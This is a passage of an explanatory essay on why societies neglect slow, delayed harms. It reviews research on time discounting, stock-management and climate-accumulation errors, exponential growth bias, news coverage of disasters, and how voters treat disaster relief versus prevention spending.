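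Two other tests led to the same conclusion. Enke and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to have missed their best choice, and those who felt confident discounted almost exponentially. When the researchers wrote the payments or delays as complicated algebraic expressions, participants' discounting became more hyperbolic.

These results don't rule out present bias. Researchers can test for it more directly by delaying both payments by the same amount and checking whether people become more patient. Ruggeri and colleagues used essentially this test, and Enke and colleagues found that arithmetic errors don't distort it. We also can't use the mirrors to judge whether someone's underlying discount rate is too high, because a person can do the sums perfectly and still care very little about next year. The experiments used money and food-delivery vouchers rather than lives or pollution.

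Experts who use spreadsheets should avoid much of this problem, because the software will apply a discount rate correctly over any number of years. Ministers are more likely to make the error if they read the undiscounted figure and adjust it in their heads. But the error may lead them to give distant harm too much weight. At a rate of 3%, damage of £1 billion in 45 years has a present value of £264 million. If ministers respond to long delays as the participants responded to long chains of shrinking, they will give the damage more weight than that, and a correct calculation would rank it lower.

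There is also some evidence that people don't fully endorse their impatience. Enke and Graeber, in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, found that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. They might have been correcting a choice they already doubted, or just deferring to the expert. To tell which, we would need to know whether they would have followed advice to be *less* patient just as often.

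### Does climate change seem far away?

Weber attributed the lack of alarm about global warming partly to people picturing it as a distant, abstract event. Psychologists call this psychological distance, which can be in time, in place or between people. Many campaigners have tried to make climate change seem closer.

van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed the research and found little support for this approach. Opinion polls show that most people already think climate change is happening now and nearby. Those who see it as more distant don't necessarily do less about it, and making it seem closer doesn't reliably lead people to do more.

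This is a serious problem for the view that climate action is weak because people think the danger lies in the future. It is less of a problem for the claim that people discount later harm, because someone can notice this summer's heatwave, agree that climate change has begun, and still give too little weight to much worse damage in 2080. Action is also an imperfect measure of concern, since a very worried person may conclude that nothing they do will make much difference.

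### From years to decades

Under the hyperbolic formula, people who discount steeply at first discount more gently later, so individual impatience is too weak over decades to explain why governments neglect slow risks. Hardisty and Weber's average k for a fine was 0.06. Extended to 40 years, this leaves a loss with 29% of its weight, compared with 31% at a steady 3% a year. Their k for winning money leaves 7% of the weight, the same as a steady rate of 7% a year. So even people who seem very impatient about next year's winnings discount over 40 years at a rate within the official range.

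Extending a one-year answer to 40 years is risky, but Hardisty and Weber's third study supports the general pattern. On average, participants thought 28 days of worse air now was as bad as 34 days a year from now or 58 days ten years from now. These answers imply annual discount rates of 21% over one year and about 7.5% over ten.

Present bias also has a limited effect over long periods. If officials had a β of 0.85, they would refuse to pay today for protection with later benefits worth between 1 and about 1.18 times its cost, but they would plan to buy it next year. When next year came, they would postpone it again. This could explain why a government keeps putting off a modestly worthwhile measure, but not why it neglects one with benefits worth five times the cost. β also lowers the weight of everything that isn't immediate by the same proportion, so it discourages preparation for an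 earthquake in two years as much as prevention of cancers in forty.

Most of the money experiments also ask people about their own future, whereas policy mainly affects other people. Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, argues for treating the two separately. A smoker who ignores their own lung cancer risk might still want the government to protect children not yet born. *Discounting Behavior and Environmental Decisions* (2009) similarly contrasts people's calls for governments to use low discount rates for climate change with households' failure to make energy savings that would soon pay for themselves. If insulation pays for itself in three years and lasts for ten, it earns about 31% a year. A household that turns this down may be impatient, short of cash or renting its home, but we can't use the 31% to predict how its members would vote on sea walls.

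Individual discounting therefore plausibly explains why people put off the cost of prevention, but it doesn't explain well why they would rank harm in 40 years far below harm in ten. It also can't explain mistakes about how much harm is coming. In all these experiments, the researchers specified how many lives, dollars or days of bad air were at stake, but a health ministry deciding whether to restrict a new chemical has to estimate the harm, often before anyone has fallen ill.

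## Do delayed effects make people misjudge the size of a harm?

A health ministry's estimate of a slow harm is hard to check because the true figure may not be known for decades. Researchers therefore use simulations, in which months pass in minutes and people's decisions can be compared with a standard. Players see the results the same day, so discounting the future can't explain much of their error.

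### Beer that is already on order

In the beer distribution game, a teaching exercise from MIT, four people run a supply chain. Each simulated week, the retailer fills customers' orders and orders more beer from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory. New beer takes three or four weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week and an unfilled order for a case costs $1, so players want to keep stock low without running out. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and players may not discuss their plans.

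*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) analysed 11 stock-management games played by 44 people, including students and senior executives. Each player started with 12 cases in stock. Customers bought four cases a week for the first four weeks, then eight a week until the game ended. Although demand changed only once, factory orders rose to an average peak of 32 cases a week. Players typically built up a backlog of 35 cases, and a few weeks later had 40 cases in stock. Their teams' costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used the same information.

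Sterman found that a formula predicted most players' orders well:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order)

Alpha (α) is the share of a shortage that the player tries to fix each week. Beta (β), which is unrelated to present bias here, is the share of the beer on order that the player takes into account. The best value of β is 1, but the average was 0.34, and only five players had a value above two-thirds.

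Suppose a factory manager is 30 cases short, tries to fix two-thirds of the shortage each week, and receives nothing for three weeks. The table shows what they order on top of normal demand.

| Share of beer on order taken into account | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 20 | 7 | 2 | 29 |
| 34% | 20 | 15 | 12 | 47 |
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

A manager who ignores the beer already on order ends up with twice what they need. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives.

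After the game, Sterman asked players to draw what they thought customers had bought. Most drew a large rise and fall and blamed the customers for their losses. Few suggested that their own orders had caused the swings, and many thought the remedy was better forecasting.

Regulators who overlook committed harm make a similar mistake. They may do too little at first and then, when illnesses keep rising after a ban, conclude that the ban has failed and add restrictions that achieve nothing. The beer game is better evidence for this overreaction than for the initial underreaction, because a player who runs out of beer notices at once.

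Large orders might also be a sensible precaution when teammates are unpredictable. Croson and Donohue (2006) reduced the uncertainty by telling everyone how demand would vary, and players still gave too little weight to beer on order. Letting them see each other's stock reduced the swings but didn't end them. Sterman doubts that real managers forget their own orders. He thinks the usual problem is that they don't know what all their competitors have ordered. Many slow risks are similar. For example, each polluter knows its own emissions but may not know the total.

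### Delays that people can see and delays they must infer

Brehmer and Elg's *Heuristics in dynamic decision making* distinguishes three parts of a feedback delay. Dead time is the wait before a decision has any effect, the time constant is how long the effect takes to develop, and the information delay is the wait before the decision maker learns of it. An asbestos ban involves all three, because employers need time to comply, deaths take decades to fall, and statisticians take time to publish the figures.

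Brehmer studied these delays with a computer game in which players send firefighting units to a forest fire that spreads while the units travel. In early experiments, people learned to allow for travel time by sending many units quickly, but they had considerable trouble with dead time and late reports. Brehmer and Nählinder suggest in *Achieving what cannot be done* that travel time is easier to handle because players can watch the units travelling, whereas they have to infer the other delays. With a slow risk, people usually have to infer most of the delay.

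People dealt with delay crudely even when they could see it. Brehmer and Nählinder had ten students fight a series of fires. The students sent an average of 4.2 units to distant fires that required four, but also sent 3.2 to nearby fires that required one. Brehmer and Elg found a similar habit in 46 students and called it "better safe than sorry". So people don't always respond to delay by doing too little, at least when they can see the fire. Bakken (1989), in *Learning in Dynamic Simulation Games; Using Performance as a Measure*, notes Brehmer's finding that the best players planned ahead by working out what the fire would do next.

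A few researchers have varied the length of the delay. Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, had students manage a factory whose production also affected its sales, either at once or after two or four periods. Diehl scored them by dividing the lowest achievable cost by their actual cost, so a perfect score was 1. The average was 0.55 with no delay or a two-period delay, and 0.53 with a four-period delay. The strength of production's effect on sales mattered much more. Students scored 0.70 when there was no effect and about 0.48 when it was strong.

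Diehl ran a small pilot with nine students and told them about the delay before each trial. Later experiments, including those in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995), found that delay made performance worse. But Diehl's result suggests that a delay may hurt performance less when people know how long it is.

A larger experiment more closely resembles the problem of preventing slow harm. In *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, 249 people ran a simulated service firm for four rounds of 24 quarters each. They could keep pay low and jobs simple, which raised profits quickly, or invest in skilled staff, which lowered profits at first but made the firm 50% more profitable in the end. The researchers randomly assigned people to short or long delays and paid them to find the best long-term strategy.

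Players with the long delay moved towards low pay and simple jobs, and their firms made less money. They had no reason to prefer early profits, so the delay most likely misled them about which strategy was better. Prevention also costs money before it brings benefits, so a long delay could make a good precaution look like a failure. Even so, delay, noise and the players' backgrounds together explained only 7% of the variation in performance.

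Management experience doesn't necessarily help. In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, Rahmandad and Gary (2020) found that managers were more confident in their existing beliefs than other participants, and did worse when the simulated firm didn't work as they expected.

### Does practice help?

In some tasks, a delay of a few seconds in feedback is enough to prevent learning. *A computational model of the temporal dynamics of plasticity in procedural learning* describes a 2003 experiment in which people practised sorting objects into categories. They improved when they found out half a second later whether they were right, but showed no evidence of learning when they had to wait 2.5 seconds or more. However, drivers in a simulator can get used to a fixed delay in the steering, according to *Visuomotor adaptation and savings to constant and varying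 visual feedback delays*. They can see the car drifting out of its lane and keep correcting it, but people can't practise this way with a disease that takes 30 years to appear.

Practice also has limits in business simulations. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, Paich and Sterman (1993) had people repeat the same task. Their average performance improved, but a more complicated chain of effects hurt their results as much as before, because they had not learned how the system worked.

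Explaining the system seems to help people more reliably than changing how information is displayed. *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, an experiment with simulated software projects, compared several kinds of help. People did best with "cognitive feedback", which explains how the parts of a task are related, and next best with guidance in advance. Participants in *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002) knew what made their task complicated but couldn't cope with that complexity in either of the two feedback formats they were given. Bois, in *Decision Support Within Complex Systems*, says attempts to reduce such errors have had mixed results.

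### Why carbon dioxide rises while emissions fall

People can also misjudge a slow harm by confusing how fast something is arriving with how much has built up. For example, if a bathtub is filling with the drain open, turning the tap down a little slows the rise, but the water level won't fall until less comes in than drains out.

Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere behaves roughly the same way. People emit about 40 billion tonnes a year, and the oceans and land remove about half as much. Suppose emissions fall by two billion tonnes a year while removals stay at 20 billion.

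| Years from now | Emissions (billion tonnes a year) | Removals (billion tonnes a year) | Carbon dioxide added since the start (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 20 | 75 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| 15 | 10 | 20 | 75 |

In the table, emissions fall every year, but the amount in the atmosphere keeps growing for ten years. Actual removals would also change as the oceans and plants responded to the new concentration, so the table illustrates the principle but isn't a forecast.

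In *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) gave 212 MIT graduate students a description of how carbon dioxide accumulates and a graph in which its concentration rose and then levelled off. They asked the students to sketch emissions and removals that could produce that graph. About 84% drew emissions and removals that could not produce it, and nearly two-thirds kept emissions above removals even after the concentration stopped rising. Many seem to have assumed that emissions should follow the same curve as the concentration.

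If people think that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere stops rising as soon as emissions stop rising, waiting to see how bad climate change gets will look much safer to them than it is. Sterman and Booth Sweeney therefore suggest that weak public support for cutting emissions may come from this misunderstanding rather than from high discount rates.

Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009) found the same error in a task with no climate science. In *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?*, they showed people how many shoppers entered and left a store each minute. Most participants could say when arrivals peaked, but many couldn't say when the store was fullest, which is when departures begin to outnumber arrivals. The error persisted when the researchers simplified the data, presented it differently or gave participants more motivation.

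Other studies have reduced these errors. Fischer, Degen and Funke (2015) found that people reasoned better about accumulation when they got the information in words instead of a standard graph. People also did better when Guy and colleagues (2013) compared the atmosphere to a bathtub, and when Dutt and Gonzalez (2012) had them control carbon dioxide in a simulation before answering. Some of the original error may therefore come from the graphs, since people who fail the store problem can usually fill a bath without letting it overflow.

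It is less clear how much the misunderstanding affects people's views on policy. Americans surveyed by Dryden and colleagues (2018) thought that carbon dioxide and ordinary air pollution both stay in the air for decades, but ordinary pollution lasts hours or days and carbon dioxide lasts centuries. About a quarter believed that if climate change turned out to be serious, people could stop it when it happened, as they had with air pollution. But many others wanted action at once, so people can misunderstand the delay and still support an early response.

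### Underestimating exponential growth

Some hazards grow by a similar percentage each year. People tend to underestimate such growth, an error called exponential growth bias. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, gave people a pollution index that was 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years and asked them to predict its value five years later. If the growth continues, the answer is about 22,000. In tasks like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct figure.

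Explaining exponential growth to people didn't improve their estimates, and neither did everyday experience with things that grow. Showing them the inverse quantity did help. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) found that people judged population growth more accurately from the shrinking area of land per person than from the rising number of people per square mile.

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) surveyed Americans in March 2020, when COVID-19 cases were rising quickly, and found that people thought of the growth as roughly linear. Participants who were told to avoid this mistake gave higher estimates of the growth and became more supportive of social distancing. This is some of the best evidence that misjudging a growing harm affects what people want done about it.

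Schonger and Sele (2020) looked for better ways to describe an epidemic. Most participants drastically underestimated how many cases measures such as distancing would prevent. They did better when the researchers gave doubling times instead of daily percentages. When the question was how much time the measures would gain, the median answer was correct. Suppose 1,000 cases double every three days, and distancing lengthens the doubling time to six days. After 30 days there will be 32,000 cases instead of just over a million, so distancing prevents about 992,000. It also doubles the time it takes to reach a million cases, from 30 days to 60, which is much easier to work out.

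This bias affects estimates of hazards that grow quickly, whether or not their harm is delayed. A regulator who has it will underestimate both an epidemic and the illnesses a new chemical will cause. It is most dangerous when the latency is long, because the regulator will also underestimate how much committed harm has built up unseen. But real growth eventually slows, so someone who extends an exponential curve too far can overestimate the harm by just as much.

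### Learning from experience and from description

Weber's argument about worry relied on the idea that people treat rare events differently depending on how they learn about them. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reviews the evidence. One experiment offered a choice between losing 3 for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. When people read these odds, most chose the certain loss. When they learned the odds by drawing samples, most took the gamble. Across a large set of such experiments, the average gap between the two ways of learning was 13.3 percentage points for events with a probability of 5% or less.

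One reason is that small samples often contain no rare events. Someone who samples the gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss, but will almost certainly see it eventually if they keep sampling.

A larger sample may not reveal a delayed harm. Suppose a chemical kills 10% of the people who work with it. If it kills them at once, a manager with 100 workers has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of seeing no deaths. If it kills them after 20 years, a manager who watches 100 workers for their first ten years will see none. Watching another thousand workers for the same period would make the manager more confident in the wrong conclusion that the chemical is safe.

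Experience can also make people dismiss a sudden danger. Hertwig and Wulff describe how calmly people in Seoul respond to North Korean missile tests after more than a hundred of them. Yet South Korea reacted to COVID-19 much faster than most countries, probably because an outbreak of another coronavirus in 2015 had gone badly. Experience therefore leads people to take risks more seriously when they have recently been hurt by them, whether those risks are sudden or slow.

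Descriptions can inform people about harms that haven't happened yet. But Hertwig and Wulff warn that merely presenting an event can make it seem more likely than it is, so a warning about a distant harm may lead people to overestimate it.

### Forgetting what used to be normal

People who experience a gradual change may not notice it, because their idea of what is normal changes too. Moore and colleagues studied this using more than two billion social media posts from the United States in *Rapidly Declining Remarkability of Temperature Anomalies May Obscure Public Perception of Climate Change* (2019). People posted about the weather more when the temperature was unusual for their county at that time of year, but less after a few years of similar temperatures. They seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

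If people compare today's temperature with the average from two to eight years ago, steady warming never looks dramatic. If temperatures rise by 0.3°C a decade, the difference will be about 0.15°C this year and still about 0.15°C in 50 years, when the total rise has reached 1.5°C.

Moore and colleagues also checked whether people had adapted to extreme temperatures. Posts written in those temperatures remained just as negative even after people had stopped remarking on the weather, so it still bothered them although it no longer seemed unusual. But people tend to post about what they find worth mentioning, and they may stop mentioning the heat while still knowing that summers used to be cooler.

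Better displays can make a gradual change easier to notice. In *Binary Climate Data Visuals Amplify Perceived Impact of Climate Change* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues showed some people a chart of a town's winter temperatures over many years and others a chart of whether the local lake had frozen each winter. The two charts reflected equivalent warming, but people who saw the lake chart thought climate change had had a greater impact. The difference was 0.4 standard deviations, so the average person in the lake group gave a higher rating than about two-thirds of the temperature group.

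The researchers think the lake chart works by creating an illusion of a sudden shift. A run of frozen winters followed by a run of unfrozen ones looks like a break, even if the temperature rose steadily. The result is unusually direct evidence that the same change seems worse when it looks abrupt. It doesn't establish that people who saw the temperature chart underestimated the impact, because there was no correct rating and people who saw the lake chart may have overestimated it.

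### From wrong sizes to wrong rankings

An error in estimating harm changes the order of two risks only if it affects one much more than the other. Suppose one disease causes 100 cases this year and doubles every year, a second also starts at 100 but doubles every two years, and a third causes a steady 3,000 a year. Six years from now, the first will cause 6,400 cases a year and the second 800. Someone who watches these two grow for two years, and assumes each will keep rising by its average yearly increase so far, will predict 1,000 and 400. They will correctly rank the first disease above the second, but wrongly rank it below the third.

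This suggests that the errors matter most when people compare a growing or hidden hazard with a stable, visible one, as they often do when comparing slow risks with sudden ones. But none of these experiments asked people to rank several real hazards before and after correcting their mistakes. Lammers and colleagues measured support for distancing, but not whether people would have prioritized it over preventing car accidents or heart disease. The order of two options did reverse in Hertwig and Wulff's gambles, but neither option involved a delay.

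Correcting people's estimates might also have little effect on their priorities. In Friedman's survey, people's estimates of the harm a risk had caused over the past year were only weakly related to whether they wanted the government to spend more on it. Researchers could test this by showing people either the temperature chart or the lake chart, then asking them to divide a budget between climate change and earthquakes. If the lake chart changed people's ratings but not their budgets, their perception of gradual change would be a poor explanation for how they rank slow risks.

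## Do news coverage, public spending and official risk lists favour sudden harm?

Journalists choose whether to report a drought or an earthquake, and governments divide money between them. These choices leave records, so researchers can check whether sudden harm gets more than its fair share without asking people about hypothetical disasters. The fair share depends on the standard used. Most researchers compare coverage and spending with deaths or damage, but editors also have to consider what is new, and officials have to consider where money will help.

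### Television news and disaster relief

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people. On the same day, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta, and the American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, they had covered an Indian storm that killed 250 people. The victims of the 1998 storm received US government relief because the American ambassador declared it a disaster, while the victims of the 1999 storm received none.

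Two storms are weak evidence. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Eisensee and Strömberg looked for the same pattern among about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The worst disasters attract both news coverage and aid, so they couldn't simply compare disasters that made the news with those that didn't. They needed something that affects coverage but is unrelated to how much help the victims need.

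They used two such things. One was the Olympic Games, which take up a lot of airtime, and the other was how busy the news was, measured by the minutes each evening's broadcasts spent on their top three items. On the day of the O.J. Simpson verdict in 1995, those items took 16 and a half minutes, about twice as long as usual.

A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to appear on the news and 6 points less likely to receive American relief. These effects are large, since only about 10% of all disasters made the news and 20% received relief. A disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. Periods with a lot of other news had a similar effect.

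The drop in relief during the Olympics was just as large when Eisensee and Strömberg left out the politically controversial Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984, which suggests that it didn't happen because the Games distract officials as well as journalists. Baseball's World Series seemed to have a similar effect, although it gets much less airtime and the result could be due to chance.

News coverage matters most when the decision to send relief is a close one. The American government would have helped after the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake regardless of coverage. On average, Eisensee and Strömberg think coverage raises the chance of relief by no more than about 16 percentage points. For disasters that make the news only on a quiet day, they estimate an increase of about 70 points, though with a wide margin of error.

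### One volcano death and 40,000 deaths from hunger

The networks covered about 30% of earthquakes and volcanic disasters, but fewer than 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. Eisensee and Strömberg calculated that for every person a volcano kills, a food shortage would have to kill 38,920 people to have the same chance of coverage. Our World in Data's *Not all deaths are equal* (2017), among others, repeats this figure.

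We shouldn't take the ratio literally. The average volcanic disaster in the data killed 853 people, so a food shortage would have to kill 33 million to get as much news coverage. That is about 110 times the death toll of the deadliest disaster in the sample. The sample also included only 38 food shortages, and Our World in Data reports that 3% of them made the news, so only about one was covered.

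The ratio is also very sensitive to small errors in the estimated gap in the chance of coverage, because that chance rises slowly with the number of deaths. Ten times as many deaths added only about ten percentage points. A ratio of 38,920 therefore implies a gap of about 46 points between volcanoes and food shortages. If the real gap were 36 points, the ratio would be about 4,000. The finding that food shortages get less coverage is therefore much more certain than the size of the ratio.

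Some of the gap may come from how the researchers counted coverage. They looked for stories from two days before each disaster's recorded date until 40 days after. That window suits a volcanic eruption, but a famine may reach the news months after food begins to run out. The researchers would have recorded such a famine as uncovered.

Relief did not follow coverage closely, as the table shows.

| Disaster | Average deaths | Share on television news | Share receiving US relief |
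|---|---|---|---|
| Drought | 18,657 | Under 5% | 30% |
| Volcano | 853 | About 30% | 27% |
| Earthquake | 1,522 | About 30% | 21% |
| Food shortage | 4,293 | Under 5% | 13% |
| Epidemic | 249 | Under 5% | 12% |

Droughts received relief more often than earthquakes, although television mostly ignored them, so officials clearly had other ways of learning about slow disasters. But droughts also killed about 12 times as many people on average, so officials may still have helped too rarely. Eisensee and Strömberg establish only that if two disasters are otherwise alike, the one that appeals more to television news is more likely to get help.

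They contrast their results with the economist Amartya Sen's 1984 argument that the media would direct government help towards famines and away from everyday hunger, because famines are more dramatic. A famine makes less dramatic television than a volcanic eruption, but more than everyday hunger does, so it can be either the slower or the more sudden harm in a comparison. On this view, everyday hunger, the slowest of the three, gets the least attention.

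### Spectacle or speed?

A newer, worldwide study by the economists Thiemo Fetzer and Prashant Garg, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, examined foreign coverage of more than 2,600 disasters since 2016. According to the University of Bonn's *Droughts and Floods Attract Little Media Attention* (2026), journalists were most likely to report sudden disasters that produced dramatic pictures, such as earthquakes, volcanic eruptions, avalanches and forest fires. Droughts got little attention outside the countries they affected, but so did floods.

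Fetzer and Garg (2025) measured how much more often foreign media mentioned a country in the three days after a disaster began there. Their paper, *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, is an earlier version that covered 3,769 disasters.

| Disaster | Increase in foreign coverage of the country |
|---|---|
| Earthquake | 7.4% |
| Technological accident, such as a transport disaster | 2.9% |
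| Wildfire | 2.1% |
| Storm | 1.3% |
| Flood, drought or extreme temperatures | No consistent increase |

The result for droughts is weak evidence, because a drought has no obvious first day. Even if newspapers wrote about one for months, a three-day window would probably miss the coverage. Fetzer and Garg also tried a window from seven days before the start to seven days after, which helps with forecast floods but not much with droughts.

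The result for floods is stronger evidence that editors don't simply prefer sudden events, because a river can flood a town within hours. Floods may get less coverage than earthquakes because they kill fewer people. In Eisensee and Strömberg's older data, the average flood killed 170 people and the average earthquake 1,522, and Fetzer and Garg found that coverage rises substantially once a disaster has killed more than 20. But wildfires now get more foreign coverage than floods, even though fires killed only 19 people on average in the older data. Dramatic pictures explain this better than either speed or deaths.

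Personal ties between countries also affect coverage. Fetzer and Garg estimate that a storm that kills 62 people in Mexico gets about as much coverage in Germany as one that kills 100 in Bangladesh. A disaster's type, death toll and duration explained only about 12% of the variation in coverage, and adding personal ties raised this to 19%. An editor's decision about a particular disaster therefore depends mostly on things the researchers did not measure.

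Neither study includes the slowest hazards. The database that Eisensee and Strömberg used listed a disaster only if it killed at least ten people, affected at least a hundred, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international help. Asbestos kills far more than ten people, but it couldn't be listed because it isn't an event with a date.

News of a slow disaster could often do more good than news of a sudden one because, as Our World in Data points out, gradual disasters leave more time for prevention. A report in the second month of a drought might bring food before anyone starves, whereas many of an earthquake's victims die before reporters arrive. Networks that skip droughts may be good at keeping viewers, but they are making a serious mistake if we judge coverage by the lives it could save.

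### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, used results from five American presidential elections in more than 3,000 counties to examine whether voters reward spending on disaster relief or on preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

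Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief. If a county's relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person in the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes.

Yet preparedness seemed to be excellent value. Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with government spending on preparedness there over the previous two election cycles. They estimated that a 1% increase in spending, or $6.7 million, prevented about $49.4 million of damage over the next four years, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Including the benefits in later years raised the estimate to about $15 per dollar, assuming an interest rate of 4% and that the protection loses 6% of its value a year.

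A discount rate of 7% would give about $11, so the choice of rate matters much less here than for cancers decades away. Statistical uncertainty matters more, because the margin of error in the first step implies a range from roughly $3 to $27. Healy and Malhotra also warn that $15 is an average. If the government has already paid for the most urgent projects, the next dollar will prevent less damage.

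The evidence is mixed on whether voters care too little about the future, as the word "myopic" in the title suggests. If voters had short memories, they should have responded most to spending just before an election, but they responded about as much to spending over the previous three years. If they were crediting the wrong president, projects that began and ended within one term should have won more votes, and they didn't.

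Relief won votes when it went to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops, but not when it paid for shared needs, such as clearing debris, although people benefited from both equally soon. Voters' preference for relief over preparedness is therefore at least partly a preference for private over public benefits. Healy and Malhotra couldn't check whether voters would reward preparedness that paid individuals, because only 0.4% of preparedness money went to them. They also tested the timing of the spending, not of the benefits, so voters may still undervalue benefits that come late.

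### What voters say they want

In surveys, however, the same public says it favours prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, asked 2,932 Americans whether the government should give priority to preventing disasters or to relief afterwards. Of these, 69% chose prevention, 20% chose relief and 11% chose "other". Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also chose prevention. The researchers ran the survey during the COVID-19 pandemic, but a second survey in 2023 produced similar results.

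People often say they support sensible things, so Gilens and colleagues tested how firmly people favoured prevention over relief. Before explaining the difference between the two, the researchers asked people to write down what came to mind about disaster spending. About 30% mentioned prevention and 33% mentioned relief. Support for prevention stayed well ahead after people had read arguments for both sides.

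They also asked people to judge imaginary governors seeking re-election. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and others had refused to. Paying for prevention improved a governor's support 3.3 times as much as paying for relief. Since each person judged several governors, people may have guessed from the contrast what the researchers were looking for. But the result was the same when the researchers used only the first governor each person saw.

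Gilens and colleagues found 11 referendums between 1990 and 2022 in which state legislatures asked voters to approve measures purely for disaster prevention. Voters approved nine of the 11 (82%), compared with 75% of all referendums put forward by state legislatures over a similar period. If one more had failed, the rate would have been 73%. The comparison is good evidence against the idea that voters dislike prevention, but not that they prefer it to other measures.

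Legislators also choose when to hold these votes. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, Californians voted by 64% to 36% to borrow about $4 billion for flood defences and related work. Supporters mentioned Katrina in their ballot argument. Interest can fade quickly after a disaster, even among its victims. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. Asking for one priority instead of two exaggerates the fall, but probably doesn't explain all of it.

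Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparation. Between 1985 and 2010, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparation, so preparation got about 3% of the total. The public may not put prevention first, but it would spend a far larger share on it than the government did.

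Bechtel and Mannino's survey also helps separate impatience from other reasons for neglecting prevention. People who described themselves as more patient gave more to preparation, as we would expect if delay puts people off. But the most patient group gave only about $2 million more than the least patient, out of $100 million. Telling people how much damage preparation could have prevented during Katrina had a larger effect, about $5 million. So ignorance about what prevention achieves may matter more than impatience, although a single question is a crude measure of patience.

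Living through a disaster made no clear difference to how people divided a budget between relief and prevention, whether Bechtel and Mannino asked them about their own experience or used records of damage and injuries where they lived. This is evidence against part of Weber's account of slow risks, which relies on experience causing worry and worry leading to precautions. People who have been through a flood may worry more and want more of both relief and prevention, which would leave the division unchanged. But experience also did not increase support for a local flood dam, and that question did not involve relief.

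### How both findings can be true

Voters can reward prevention only if they know about it. Suppose a governor's flood defences would make informed voters 10 percentage points more likely to support the governor, about the increase Gilens and colleagues found for people who would "definitely" vote for a governor. If only one voter in a hundred has heard of the defences, the governor gains a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero in Healy and Malhotra's data.

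Federal spending on disaster preparedness probably goes almost unnoticed. Excluding fire department grants, it came to between $0.53 and $1.59 per person in the three years before each election. When a levee works, reporters have no flood to cover and residents can't see the damage it prevented, whereas victims see a relief payment arrive in their bank accounts.

One preparedness programme that involved residents directly may have won votes for the party in power. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters together with local businesses and leaders. Healy and Malhotra report that the change in vote share from 1996 to 2000 was 1.9 percentage points more favourable to the Democrats, who then held the presidency, in counties with these grants than elsewhere. FEMA did not choose the communities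 at random, so other differences could explain this.

Politicians may also misread voters. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), cited by Gilens and colleagues, found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. A legislator who believes this has little reason to fund prevention or advertise it. Voters then have no prevention efforts to reward, and the election results seem to confirm the legislator's belief.

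Voters may sincerely prefer prevention but never let it decide their vote. The survey told respondents only how imaginary governors had handled disasters and whether the respondents had voted for them before, whereas a presidential election involves hundreds of issues. Disaster victims who want relief, however, may care about little else. Researchers could test how much visibility matters by publicising prevention projects in randomly chosen counties before an election. If the governing party gained no votes there, ignorance of such projects would be a poor explanation for the election results.

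### Late benefits are not the same as slow harm

These studies compare two ways of dealing with disasters that are mostly sudden. The benefit of a flood dam comes late, but the flood it holds back would do its damage in a few days. The evidence is therefore about whether people neglect delayed benefits, not slow hazards.

If late benefits discourage spending, they should discourage it for both sudden and slow risks. Whether a dam prevents a flood in 2040 or a chemical ban prevents cancers in 2040, voters have to pay now for a benefit they can't yet see. The American figures suggest that governments also neglect sudden disasters until they happen.

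Sudden and slow harms differ in the attention and money they attract afterwards. A flood brings news coverage, a disaster declaration and money for the victims, some of which may pay for better defences. Cancer patients who worked with the same chemical fall ill in different years and different towns, so there is no single event for reporters to cover or a president to visit. Drought is an exception, because it develops slowly but the American government still pays relief to affected farmers.

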